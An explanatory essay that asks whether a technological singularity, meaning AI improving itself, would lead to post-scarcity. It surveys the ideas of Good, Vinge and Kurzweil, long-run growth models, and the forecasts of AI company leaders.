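# The technological singularity as a route to post-scarcity

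## What do "singularity" and "post-scarcity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress, driven by machines that improve themselves, becomes so fast that past trends no longer help predict the future. Post-scarcity is a hypothetical condition in which machines make most goods so cheaply, and with so little human labour, that everyone can easily have them. Some technologists and futurists hold that a singularity would bring about post-scarcity, because machines able to invent better machines could also invent cheaper ways of making nearly everything.

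Both terms are used loosely, especially "singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word and finds that many writers combine several of them. Four recur in most of the debate: an explosion of machine intelligence, a point beyond which nobody can forecast, an era of very rapid change, and a quantity that reaches infinity on a definite date.

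### Singularity

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's summary, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. Ulam did not mention thinking machines.

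In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce a machine with the intelligence of a human baby, and spending a little more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected this to lead to an "explosive" development of science, far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

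Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

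Good's reasoning does not show that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, as he claimed. If every machine can design a better one, improvement continues, but each improvement could be small or slow. If each were half the size of the one before, improvement would never stop, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, can therefore happen at any pace. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass human ability. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes cases where the machines need to improve only software, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

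Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine article. His better-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), describes the event as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it to the rise of human life on Earth, and reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. He suggested three routes besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

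The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), described the strong version of the claim that a horizon hides the future after superhuman intelligence. In this version, you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know its next move. Yet a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Anyone who forecasts abundance needs some such distinction between details and outcomes, because if that future were wholly unpredictable, nobody could say that it would be rich.

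The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term in a different sense. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each advance in a technology makes the next one easier. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he still expects the singularity around 2045 and ties it to the merging of human brains with AI. He does not share Vinge's pessimism about understanding what follows, because he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

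These three ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends the historical growth of computing power in a smooth line to 2099 assumes that superhuman designers will not speed it up, which contradicts Good. They also assume that the world after those designers arrive can be forecast, which contradicts the strong reading of Vinge. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's mechanism as the core meaning.

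The choice of definition affects how to read recent announcements. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" curve with no single decisive tipping point. He was describing rapid change, which is close to Kurzweil's usage. Strong evidence of rapid change would not necessarily show that an intelligence explosion in Good's sense had begun.

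### Growth and the mathematical singularity

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite or undefined, such as when a formula divides by zero. Whether a model of technology contains one depends on the kind of growth it assumes. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the percentage growth rate is constant and each doubling takes the same amount of time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

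| Years elapsed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (add 1 each year) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential (double each year) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential but always finite (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Hyperbolic (6 divided by the years left until year 6) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |

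The hyperbolic row trails all the others through year 4, but its growth rate climbs from 20 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the fifth. Going from 1 to 2 takes three years, from 2 to 4 takes eighteen months, and from 4 to 8 takes nine months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into six years.

Exponential growth has no such date, though it can still take people by surprise. Kurzweil gives the example of lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than 1 percent of a lake, seven more doublings are enough to cover all of it. The place where an exponential curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph, so the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says the trend turns explosive, is not a fixed point. A date for a singularity on an exponential trend must therefore come from something outside the curve, such as the moment when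 computers match some measure of the human brain.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the best-known route to a mathematical singularity in 1985, and Chalmers gives a version of it. Suppose that processor speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once AI systems do the designing, each doubling also makes the designers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. After four years, speed has passed every finite level. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level by the same date.

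Chalmers does not expect this to happen in the real world, because the laws of physics limit how far such a process can run. He concludes only that speed and intelligence might go far beyond human levels before reaching those limits. Kurzweil likewise says that rates of change will stay finite and that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor. Sandberg found few, if any, writers who think infinite progress plausible, and complained that critics dismiss the subject as unphysical because they assume it involves a literal infinity. A model that predicts an infinity can still be useful, since it may describe the earlier growth accurately and fail only near the critical date, when a limit it leaves out takes effect.

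Economists use elasticities to describe what speeds growth up or slows it down. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. If 1 percent more researchers produce 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Diminishing returns set in when each extra unit of an input adds less than the unit before. In research, each improvement tends to need more effort than the last, perhaps because people make the easy discoveries first. Progress can keep its pace if research effort grows fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty.

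### Scarcity and post-scarcity

Economists call a good scarce if people would want more of it than is available if it were free, which is a broader meaning than the everyday one of "rare". Tap water in a rich city is plentiful but still scarce in this sense, because the pipes, energy and labour that deliver it could be used for something else. Outdoor air is the usual example of a good that is not scarce, since one person's breathing leaves no less for anyone else. Making a good cheaper, even a thousand times cheaper, does not by itself end its scarcity in this sense.

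The term "post-scarcity" therefore implies more than most of its users intend. The most modest claim is that everyone's basic needs, such as food, shelter and medicine, could be met with very little human labour. Karl Marx described something like this in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of the 1850s, where he imagined machinery cutting necessary labour to a minimum and leaving people free to develop themselves in the arts and sciences. Commentators later called this vision "post-scarcity".

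A stronger claim is that most ordinary goods would be nearly free, including many that nobody needs for survival. The familiar example is the replicator in *Star Trek*, a machine that makes objects on request. Writers who expect real technology to produce such abundance usually point to automated factories, robots or self-replicating machines, and they generally accept that energy and raw materials would still limit production.

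In its strongest sense, "post-scarcity" means that nothing would be scarce. More production cannot achieve this, because it cannot increase the supply of some goods. For example, only one household can live in a particular house. Most writers on post-scarcity mean only that everyone's basic needs would be met or that ordinary goods would be nearly free, and many say outright that some things would stay scarce.

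Even the modest claim is about both how much an economy can produce and who receives it. A country can grow enough food for its whole population while some of its people go hungry. Because the definition of post-scarcity includes the word "everyone", economic growth alone cannot satisfy it, however fast that growth is.

A singularity and post-scarcity could each occur without the other. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would have enormous value but called it "uncertain" whether that value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. Chalmers lists an end to poverty among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among its dangers. Vinge, by contrast, imagined a future in which computers become very powerful but never "wake up". He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, even though progress would end.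 Ordinary growth could also bring great wealth without any machine improving itself. At 2 percent a year, output per person doubles about every 35 years and is eight times as large after 105 years.

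## How is a singularity supposed to bring abundance?

Most advocates start from the cost of making things. In a June 2024 essay for *The Economist*, which Bownds (2024) reposted in *How AI will transform the physical world*, Kurzweil argues that the costs of almost all goods, from food to cars, come largely from energy, raw materials and labour, including research and design. He expects AI to make all of these much cheaper, so that "most kinds of goods will become amazingly cheap and abundant".

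Advocates describe three ways a singularity could bring abundance. Machines could do research cheaply and solve the scientific problems that keep goods expensive. They could provide cheap labour by doing the physical work. They could also build more machines, including copies of themselves, so that factories multiply without people having to build each one. Turning raw materials into finished goods would then cost very little. Most advocates rely on more than one of these routes, but each depends on different technology.

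### Cheap thinking

Kurzweil's main example is solar power. He writes that 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would cover all human energy use, and that solar cells have become 99.7 percent cheaper per watt since 1975. But solar materials are still too expensive and inefficient to replace coal and gas completely, and batteries cost too much to store enough power for nights and winters. Better materials probably exist, but there are too many possible compounds for chemists to try them all. AI can search through them in simulation. Before November 2023 people had found about 20,000 stable inorganic compounds, and Google's GNoME system raised the total to 421,000. Kurzweil expects much smarter AI to find the best possible materials, which would make solar energy "almost free". Most of GNoME's compounds are computer predictions, however, and someone still has to make them, test them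 and build factories that use them.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more detailed case about medicine. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

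He reasons that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back, because the same few people often make several of them and some come long after they were possible. Biologists first came across CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so machines could work on them at the same time.

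Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. For the same reason, he rejects "the Singularity", by which he means superior intelligence transforming the world in seconds or days. Kurzweil is more optimistic about medicine and expects computer simulations to replace clinical trials entirely.

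Amodei is less confident about economies than about science. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise output per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Ten years is more realistic, because at 20 percent a year $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400, close to China's level, after ten. Population growth would slow the rise in output per person.

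In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that machine intelligence will become extremely cheap. Once machines build data centres, he expects its cost to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. He puts the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for about 29,000 such queries, though long research tasks use far more electricity. Altman also thinks AI might eventually do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month.

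### Cheap labour

An AI system that can design a better solar panel cannot necessarily install one. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that his university, Carnegie Mellon, had built computers that played chess at grandmaster level as long as someone typed in the moves, but that a robot that could find and move the actual pieces was still complex and unreliable. He explained that human ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to see and move, and perhaps less than 100,000 years learning to reason abstractly. People find seeing and moving easy only because their brains are so good at them.

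Moravec therefore expected robots to improve in roughly the order that animals did. The first general-purpose robots would have the abilities of a reptile and would follow fixed programs. Later generations would learn from experience like mammals, then rehearse tasks in a mental model of the world like primates, and finally reason like people. The last generation could run whole industries and design its own successors. Moravec compared the result to the oil-rich Gulf states, where foreign workers do much of the labour and citizens live comfortably on the proceeds. He thought common goods would be too cheap to be very profitable.

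Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, predicted at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually become irrelevant. He added that electricity and physical materials would still be constraints.

Moravec assumed that computers would keep improving about a thousandfold every twenty years, as they had for most of the century, which would be enough to produce his robots without an intelligence explosion. He also expected superintelligence that improves itself without limit, but considered it "too dangerous for Earth" and wanted to confine it to space. The people who stayed on Earth would still live in abundance.

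### Cheap matter

In a talk published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil limits the law of accelerating returns, and so his claim of exponential improvement, to information technologies such as computing. Food and housing do not obviously belong in that category, so he needs a reason to think that their prices will fall like those of computing.

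Kurzweil expects physical goods to become information technologies. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he pointed out that music had changed from records into data files and predicted that housing, clothing and everything else would follow. He said that information technology becomes 50 percent cheaper every year and that this will "drive down the cost of everything". At that rate, something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in ten years.

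A computer can copy a song at almost no cost because a song is only information, but a house also contains tonnes of timber, brick or concrete. Kurzweil's comparison works only if some machine can turn a digital design into a solid object nearly as cheaply as a computer copies a file. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted table-top devices that would rearrange molecules to make "just about anything" from inexpensive raw materials.

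Altman relies on more familiar machines. He imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots then run the whole supply chain, from mines and refineries to trucks and factories, and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Altman does not say how quickly the number of robots would double. In ten years, a million would become about a billion if the number doubled every year, but only four million if it doubled every five years.

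### The dates

| Advocate and year of forecast | Forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1993 | General-purpose robots with reptile-like abilities | 2000–2010 |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots that reason like people | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec, 1993 | People living on the output of robot industries | Around 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Table-top machines that make almost anything | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 |
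| Kurzweil, 2024 | AI that matches people at all mental tasks | 2029 |
| Amodei, 2024 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Possibly 2026, perhaps much later |
| Altman, 2025 | AI systems that produce new insights | 2026 |
| Altman, 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | Possibly 2027 |
| Altman, 2025 | "Wildly abundant" intelligence and energy | 2030s |
| Musk, 2025 | Optional work | 2035–2045 |

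Forecasts about physical machines have slipped more than forecasts about computing. Moravec expected general-purpose robots before 2010, but in 2025 Altman wrote that robots were "not yet walking the streets". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, reports that he now expects machines to assemble goods atom by atom in the 2030s, a decade later than he predicted in 2005. He also expects vertical farms to make food much cheaper and 3-D printing to end housing shortages, both by the late 2020s. But his date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029 since 1999. Amodei's expectations have also changed little. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks readers to imagine 50 million minds, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027.

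Kurzweil expects much of the abundance to arrive before the singularity. According to Nautilus, he thinks a life people now consider luxurious will be relatively inexpensive in the 2030s, at least several years before his date for the singularity. In an October 2024 interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that self-improving AI would not lead to a sudden takeoff and predicted exponential progress instead. His case for cheap goods therefore depends less on an intelligence explosion than on steady improvement in information technology. An intelligence explosion could still bring the same changes much sooner and carry them much further.

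### The argument in six premises

Advocates rarely set out the whole argument step by step. Combined, their claims give the following chain:

1. Technology, and computing above all, keeps improving at an exponential or faster pace.
2. Machines come to do the research that improves machines.
3. Each round of improvement makes the next one strong enough or fast enough for progress to accelerate.
4. Progress in AI carries over to the production of ordinary goods.
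5. Energy, materials and factories can expand to match.
6. The resulting output is cheap and available to all.

The first three premises lead to a singularity, and the last three lead from a singularity to post-scarcity. If any of the first three is false, abundance might still arrive another way, such as through robots like Moravec's. A singularity could also happen without bringing abundance for all, if any of the last three is false. Because the argument needs all six premises, it can be unlikely to hold even if each premise is likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26 percent.

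Kurzweil argues hardest for continued growth in computing. If that growth stopped too early, machines might never become able to do research. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he bases his case on a century of data about the speed and price of computers. He accepts that each technology reaches its limits, but expects a new one to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

The argument that machines will do research is based on how they already help with it. In an entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. Altman calls the use of today's AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and says that some scientists report being two or three times as productive as before. Neither point shows that machines will do all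 of the research. As long as people have to do an essential part, progress can go no faster than they can do that part.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model of how improvement feeds on itself. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself:

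d*W*/d*t* = *kW*

Here *k* is a constant, so the growth is exponential and its percentage rate never rises. To get faster growth, Kurzweil adds the amount of money spent on computing, *N*, and assumes that it also grows exponentially:

d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*

The percentage growth rate is now *kN*, which rises in this model because people keep spending more on computers. If spending stayed fixed, the growth rate would too, however good the computers became. The model also assumes that discoveries do not become harder to make. Kurzweil defends its link between knowledge and computing power as conservative, because separate inventions often multiply one another's effects, but he does not consider the possibility that each new piece of knowledge takes more work than the last. Advocates give this assumption weaker support than the other two premises that lead to a singularity.

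If progress in AI did not carry over to ordinary production, people might have brilliant software and still pay as much as ever for bread. Kurzweil gives some evidence that it does carry over. He reports that the oil company BP Amoco cut its cost of finding oil from nearly $10 a barrel in 1991 to less than $1 about ten years later, and that an internet transaction cost a bank one cent, compared with more than a dollar for one handled by a teller. But finding oil is only one part of the cost of supplying it, and the price of oil did not fall to a tenth over those years. Energy, labour and materials, the inputs Kurzweil lists, are likewise only part of the cost of a good. If land accounts for a tenth of that cost, making everything else free cuts it by only nine tenths.

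Kurzweil also predicted in 2001 that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every ten years. That would have raised growth in the United States from 3.5 percent, which he took as the conventional limit, to about 14 percent two decades later, but actual growth has been far lower.

Advocates say much less about how quickly energy, materials and factories could expand. Kurzweil's figures show that the Earth receives enough sunlight, but not how long it would take to build the panels, batteries and power lines to use it. Altman describes robots that build other robots but doesn't estimate how fast they would do it. Amodei says the speed of the physical world limits what intelligence can achieve, though he expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time.

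Kurzweil expects everyone to benefit, mainly because prices fall. He expects new medical treatments to be expensive at first and then to become widely available, as computers did. Moravec saw that low prices might not be enough. If robots replaced all paid workers and the profits were not shared, warehouses could fill with essential goods that people had no money to buy. He expected voters to prevent this by taxing robot companies and paying everyone a pension. Even then, he thought, robot services would be "inexpensive, but not free", and people would have limited incomes to spend on them.

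Altman and Amodei, who both head AI companies, think people would have to make sure that the benefits are widely shared. Altman says that abundant intelligence and energy could in theory provide anything else, but only with "good governance". He wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could produce extremely fast growth and extreme inequality together. He writes that the main challenge would then be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", rather than encouraging growth.

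## Has technological progress been accelerating?

The claim that technology improves ever faster comes mainly from Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applies the law to every "evolutionary process", including living things and technology. Each stage of such a process supplies better tools for building the next, so the rate of progress and what he calls the returns, such as speed and cheapness, grow exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

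A single method, or "paradigm", improves along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Kurzweil's argument relies on a new paradigm taking over each time an old one stalls. He gives the same answer to critics who compare technology to rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run short of food and space. He adds that technology depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which do not run out in the same way, and that computing will not approach its physical limits this century.

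Ray Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His own figure is 20,000 years, because he expects the doublings to come closer together. Nobody can check either number, since he does not explain how to measure a year's worth of progress.

### Charts of acceleration

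Kurzweil's best chart plots 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines span five technologies, from the electromechanical devices used in the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This is good evidence that progress in computing accelerated through several changes of technology.

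The trend in computing is weaker evidence about technology in general. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman points out that astronauts reached the moon and the Boeing 747 entered service about half a century earlier, and he contrasts the years since with the half century of aeronautical progress before. No new paradigm kept airliners getting faster. Kurzweil shows that new paradigms have replaced old ones in computing, but he doesn't show why a replacement must always arrive in time.

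His other main evidence is the spacing of milestones. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, while major changes during the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands of years, and early inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands. By the year 1000, a paradigm shift took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. On a graph with logarithmic scales, milestones like these fall close to a straight line.

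Much of that pattern could come from the way people choose milestones. They know recent history in more detail, so they list the World Wide Web as a separate event but compress thousands of years of improvements in farming into one entry. The graph's logarithmic scale adds to the problem, because it gives the period from 1 to 10 years ago as much room as the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. Anyone who puts a similar number of events in each will find steady acceleration towards whatever date the graph counts back from. The economist Robin Hanson drew a graph of this type for world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), counting back from 2050. He called the date "somewhat arbitrary" and added a second graph that needed no such date.

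François Meyer argued in 1947 that history was accelerating, citing upswings in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 60 percent shorter than the last. If this pattern continued, infinitely many upswings would occur before about 2180, but three gaps are far too few to establish a law. Using other measures of innovation, Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner separately argued that the rate of innovation had stopped rising and begun to fall.

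### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Economic output is a fairer test, because statisticians measure it without deciding which inventions matter. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares Kurzweil's forecast of ever faster US growth with the record. He expected annual growth to keep doubling from 3.5 percent. Between 2002 and 2024, it exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but within seven years the US entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression.

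In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that official figures miss most of the value of digital goods. His university paid $3.1 million for a computer in 1963, and all of it counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for only a few hundred dollars. Many online services are free, so they barely count. He estimated from the value of users' time that social media gave Americans more than $1 trillion of benefits a year, compared with $36 billion in advertising revenue.

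The uncounted benefits are real, but they are too small to make the forecast correct. Growth that started at 3.5 percent in 2001 and doubled every decade would have made the US economy more than four times as large by 2021. Measured output rose by only about half. To close the gap, uncounted benefits would have to be worth more than the entire measured economy, but $1 trillion was only about a twentieth of it. Even $1 trillion is a high estimate, because people who spend an hour on social media give up whatever else they would have done with that hour.

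A sudden acceleration would be easy to recognize. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to recent US growth and projected it through 2027. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside the model's 99 percent range. A quarter at 5 percent would not, so it would be little evidence of whether a new era had begun.

### More people, more ideas

The case for acceleration is stronger over much longer periods. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer studied estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from AD 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year.

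Kremer explains this with a feedback loop. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so one inventor can benefit everyone. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. Let *p* be the population, *A* the level of technology and *g* the research productivity of each person. The growth rate of technology is then

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *gp*

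The second half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population rises until people are poor again. Better farming therefore leads to more people instead of richer people. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before. If *α* is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, the growth rate of population is

(1/*p*) d*p*/d*t* = *gp*/(1 − *α*)

For example, if *α* is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people. The larger population then invents more. Because *p* appears on the right side of the equation, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic.

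Across 37 periods, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual population growth. He then looked for places where the feedback between population and technology had run separately. After the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions could support more people and so should have developed faster. Kremer fitted his model to the Old World and used it to predict the other regions' population densities in 1500.

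| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | 0 | Not calculated |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their size. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The population of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size made no difference, the chance of five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The model also predicts less than a sixth of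 the actual population density in the Americas.

The ancient figures are rough as well. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer used from 10,000 BC onwards, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." But no plausible error is large enough for Stone Age populations to have grown as fast as modern ones, so the long acceleration is real, though its exact shape is uncertain.

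### Sudden jumps or a smooth curve

Hanson describes that history as a series of jumps between periods of exponential growth, which he calls growth modes. In the version he prefers, world output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another jump of similar size occurred, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century and suggested that a possible cause was machines that replace most human labour.

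Two jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and the model has predicted timing poorly. When Hanson fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. Fitted to data up to 2000, it predicted that the industrial mode would overtake the farming mode in 2020. The formula implies that output should then have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year, but by Roodman's figures it doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of only 3.7 percent a year. Hanson reached a later date by another method in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), where he extended trends in growth and saving since 1750 and concluded that very fast growth might be about 150 years away.

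Roodman instead fits one accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. He starts from this equation, where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants:

d*y*/d*t* = *sy*<sup>1+*B*</sup>

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman adds random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, so that history could have gone differently. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. In the fitted model, output is almost certain to reach infinity, with a median date of 2047, although he had hoped that the shocks would make this avoidable.

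Roodman takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could rise sharply or collapse. He does not believe that output will become infinite. He also ran a simulation without random shocks, in which output depends on inputs including labour, capital and technology. When he added natural resources that a growing economy could use up, output exploded and then crashed. He tested the model that includes shocks by using earlier data to predict later output. Growth from 1820 to 1913 was faster than it predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. To reach infinity in 2047, world output would have to grow by an average of about 11 percent a year from 2019 to 2037, when it would be about $500 trillion, nearly seven times its 2019 level.

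An older forecast of this type has fared badly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated, probably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. World population is a little over 8 billion. Its growth rate peaked in 1968 at 2.1 percent a year and has since fallen by more than half.

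### Why the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth slowed. People can have only so many children, so once technology improved quickly enough, population could no longer keep up and incomes rose. Kremer cites several reasons why richer people then had fewer children, including more education and higher wages, which meant that parents, especially women, gave up more income when they spent time raising children. Economic growth therefore stopped producing ever more potential inventors. Population growth slowed because of this fall in births rather than the famine or overcrowding that Malthus would have expected.

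Growth in the richest countries has been steady, after accelerating for thousands of years. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, where Roodman also worked, describes growth in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. He argues that standard theories of how research drives growth, combined with the fall in birth rates, explain both the acceleration and the steady period after it.

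Roodman is less sure that economists understand the steady period. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person did not fall with it. He also notes that the usual models produce steady growth only because economists assume technology improves at a steady rate. He therefore leaves open the possibility that the past two centuries are a pause in a longer acceleration.

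Growth seems to have slowed since about 1970, rather than paused. US output per hour of work grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only about half as fast from 2007 to 2019. It grew faster for a time around 2000, when Kurzweil wrote his essay. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Callum Jones, David López-Salido and Thomas Philippon argue that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by the equal percentages that exponential growth would require. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200.

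Their finding does not rule out acceleration over the centuries. In an earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon found that the yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this account, progress speeds up in occasional steps, and its percentage growth rate falls between those steps.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

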